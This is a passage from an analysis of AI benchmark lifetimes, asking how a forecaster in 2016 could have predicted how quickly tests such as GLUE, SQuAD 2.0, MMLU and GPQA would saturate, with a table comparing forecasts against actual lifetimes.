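A forecaster who averaged progress over a fixed list of tests would have concluded that AI was slowing down in the year ChatGPT appeared. Average progress on a fixed list slows as the tests age, regardless of how the technology is advancing. Replacing many saturated tests with new ones makes progress seem rapid, because scores on new tests tend to rise steeply at first.

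### The view from 2016

In a sense, a forecaster could have noticed before 2017 that benchmark lifetimes were getting shorter, since four benchmarks put in order of release showed an impressive trend. MNIST, from 1998, had lasted about fifteen years, and the ImageNet contest, from 2010, less than five. Facebook's bAbI and DeepMind's CNN/Daily Mail, both from 2015, had little useful life left by the end of 2016.

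But the forecaster would have had good reasons to distrust this pattern of shorter lifetimes. No test from 2015 could have a recorded lifetime of more than two years by then, so the latest tests on a list of finished ones were bound to have short lifetimes. The two recent tests had also ended early because bAbI scores started near the ceiling and many CNN questions were unusable. Most of the language metrics that Eckersley and Nasser would soon collect were still unsolved.

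A better approach was to estimate a benchmark's lifetime from the starting gap between the best system and people, and a known rate of improvement. The natural choices for that rate were ImageNet, where error fell 35% a year from 2012 to 2016, and Switchboard, where it fell 17.5% a year. If the best system got half the answers on a new test wrong and people got a tenth wrong, the test would last 3.7 years at ImageNet's rate and 8.4 at Switchboard's. bAbI and CNN/Daily Mail had short lives, so it was also reasonable to allow for a lifetime of about one year. A sensible forecast in 2016 would therefore have been around four years, with a range from one to nine.

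The same method can be checked against the tests that followed, if the forecaster is told each test's starting score and human score.

| Test | Forecast at ImageNet's rate | Forecast at Switchboard's rate | Actual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 24 months | 53 months | 14 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 32 months | 73 months | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | 29 months | 64 months | 20 months |
| MMLU | 47 months | 106 months | 39 months |
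| GPQA | 20 months | 44 months | 10 months |

All the forecasts are too long. Those based on ImageNet's rate of progress are off by 8 to 23 months, with the largest error on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT arrived four months after the benchmark's release. Language benchmarks therefore saturated faster than the older record suggested, though usually by a factor of two or less after accounting for the starting gap. The comparison favors the forecaster, because starting scores from 2018 and later already reflect progress made after the cut-off.

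The method cannot be used to forecast the lifetime of a test on which systems scored near chance, because there is no rate to apply until scores start to rise. LAMBADA's lifetime of almost four years happens to match the central forecast, but a forecaster could as easily have expected it to last one year or ten.
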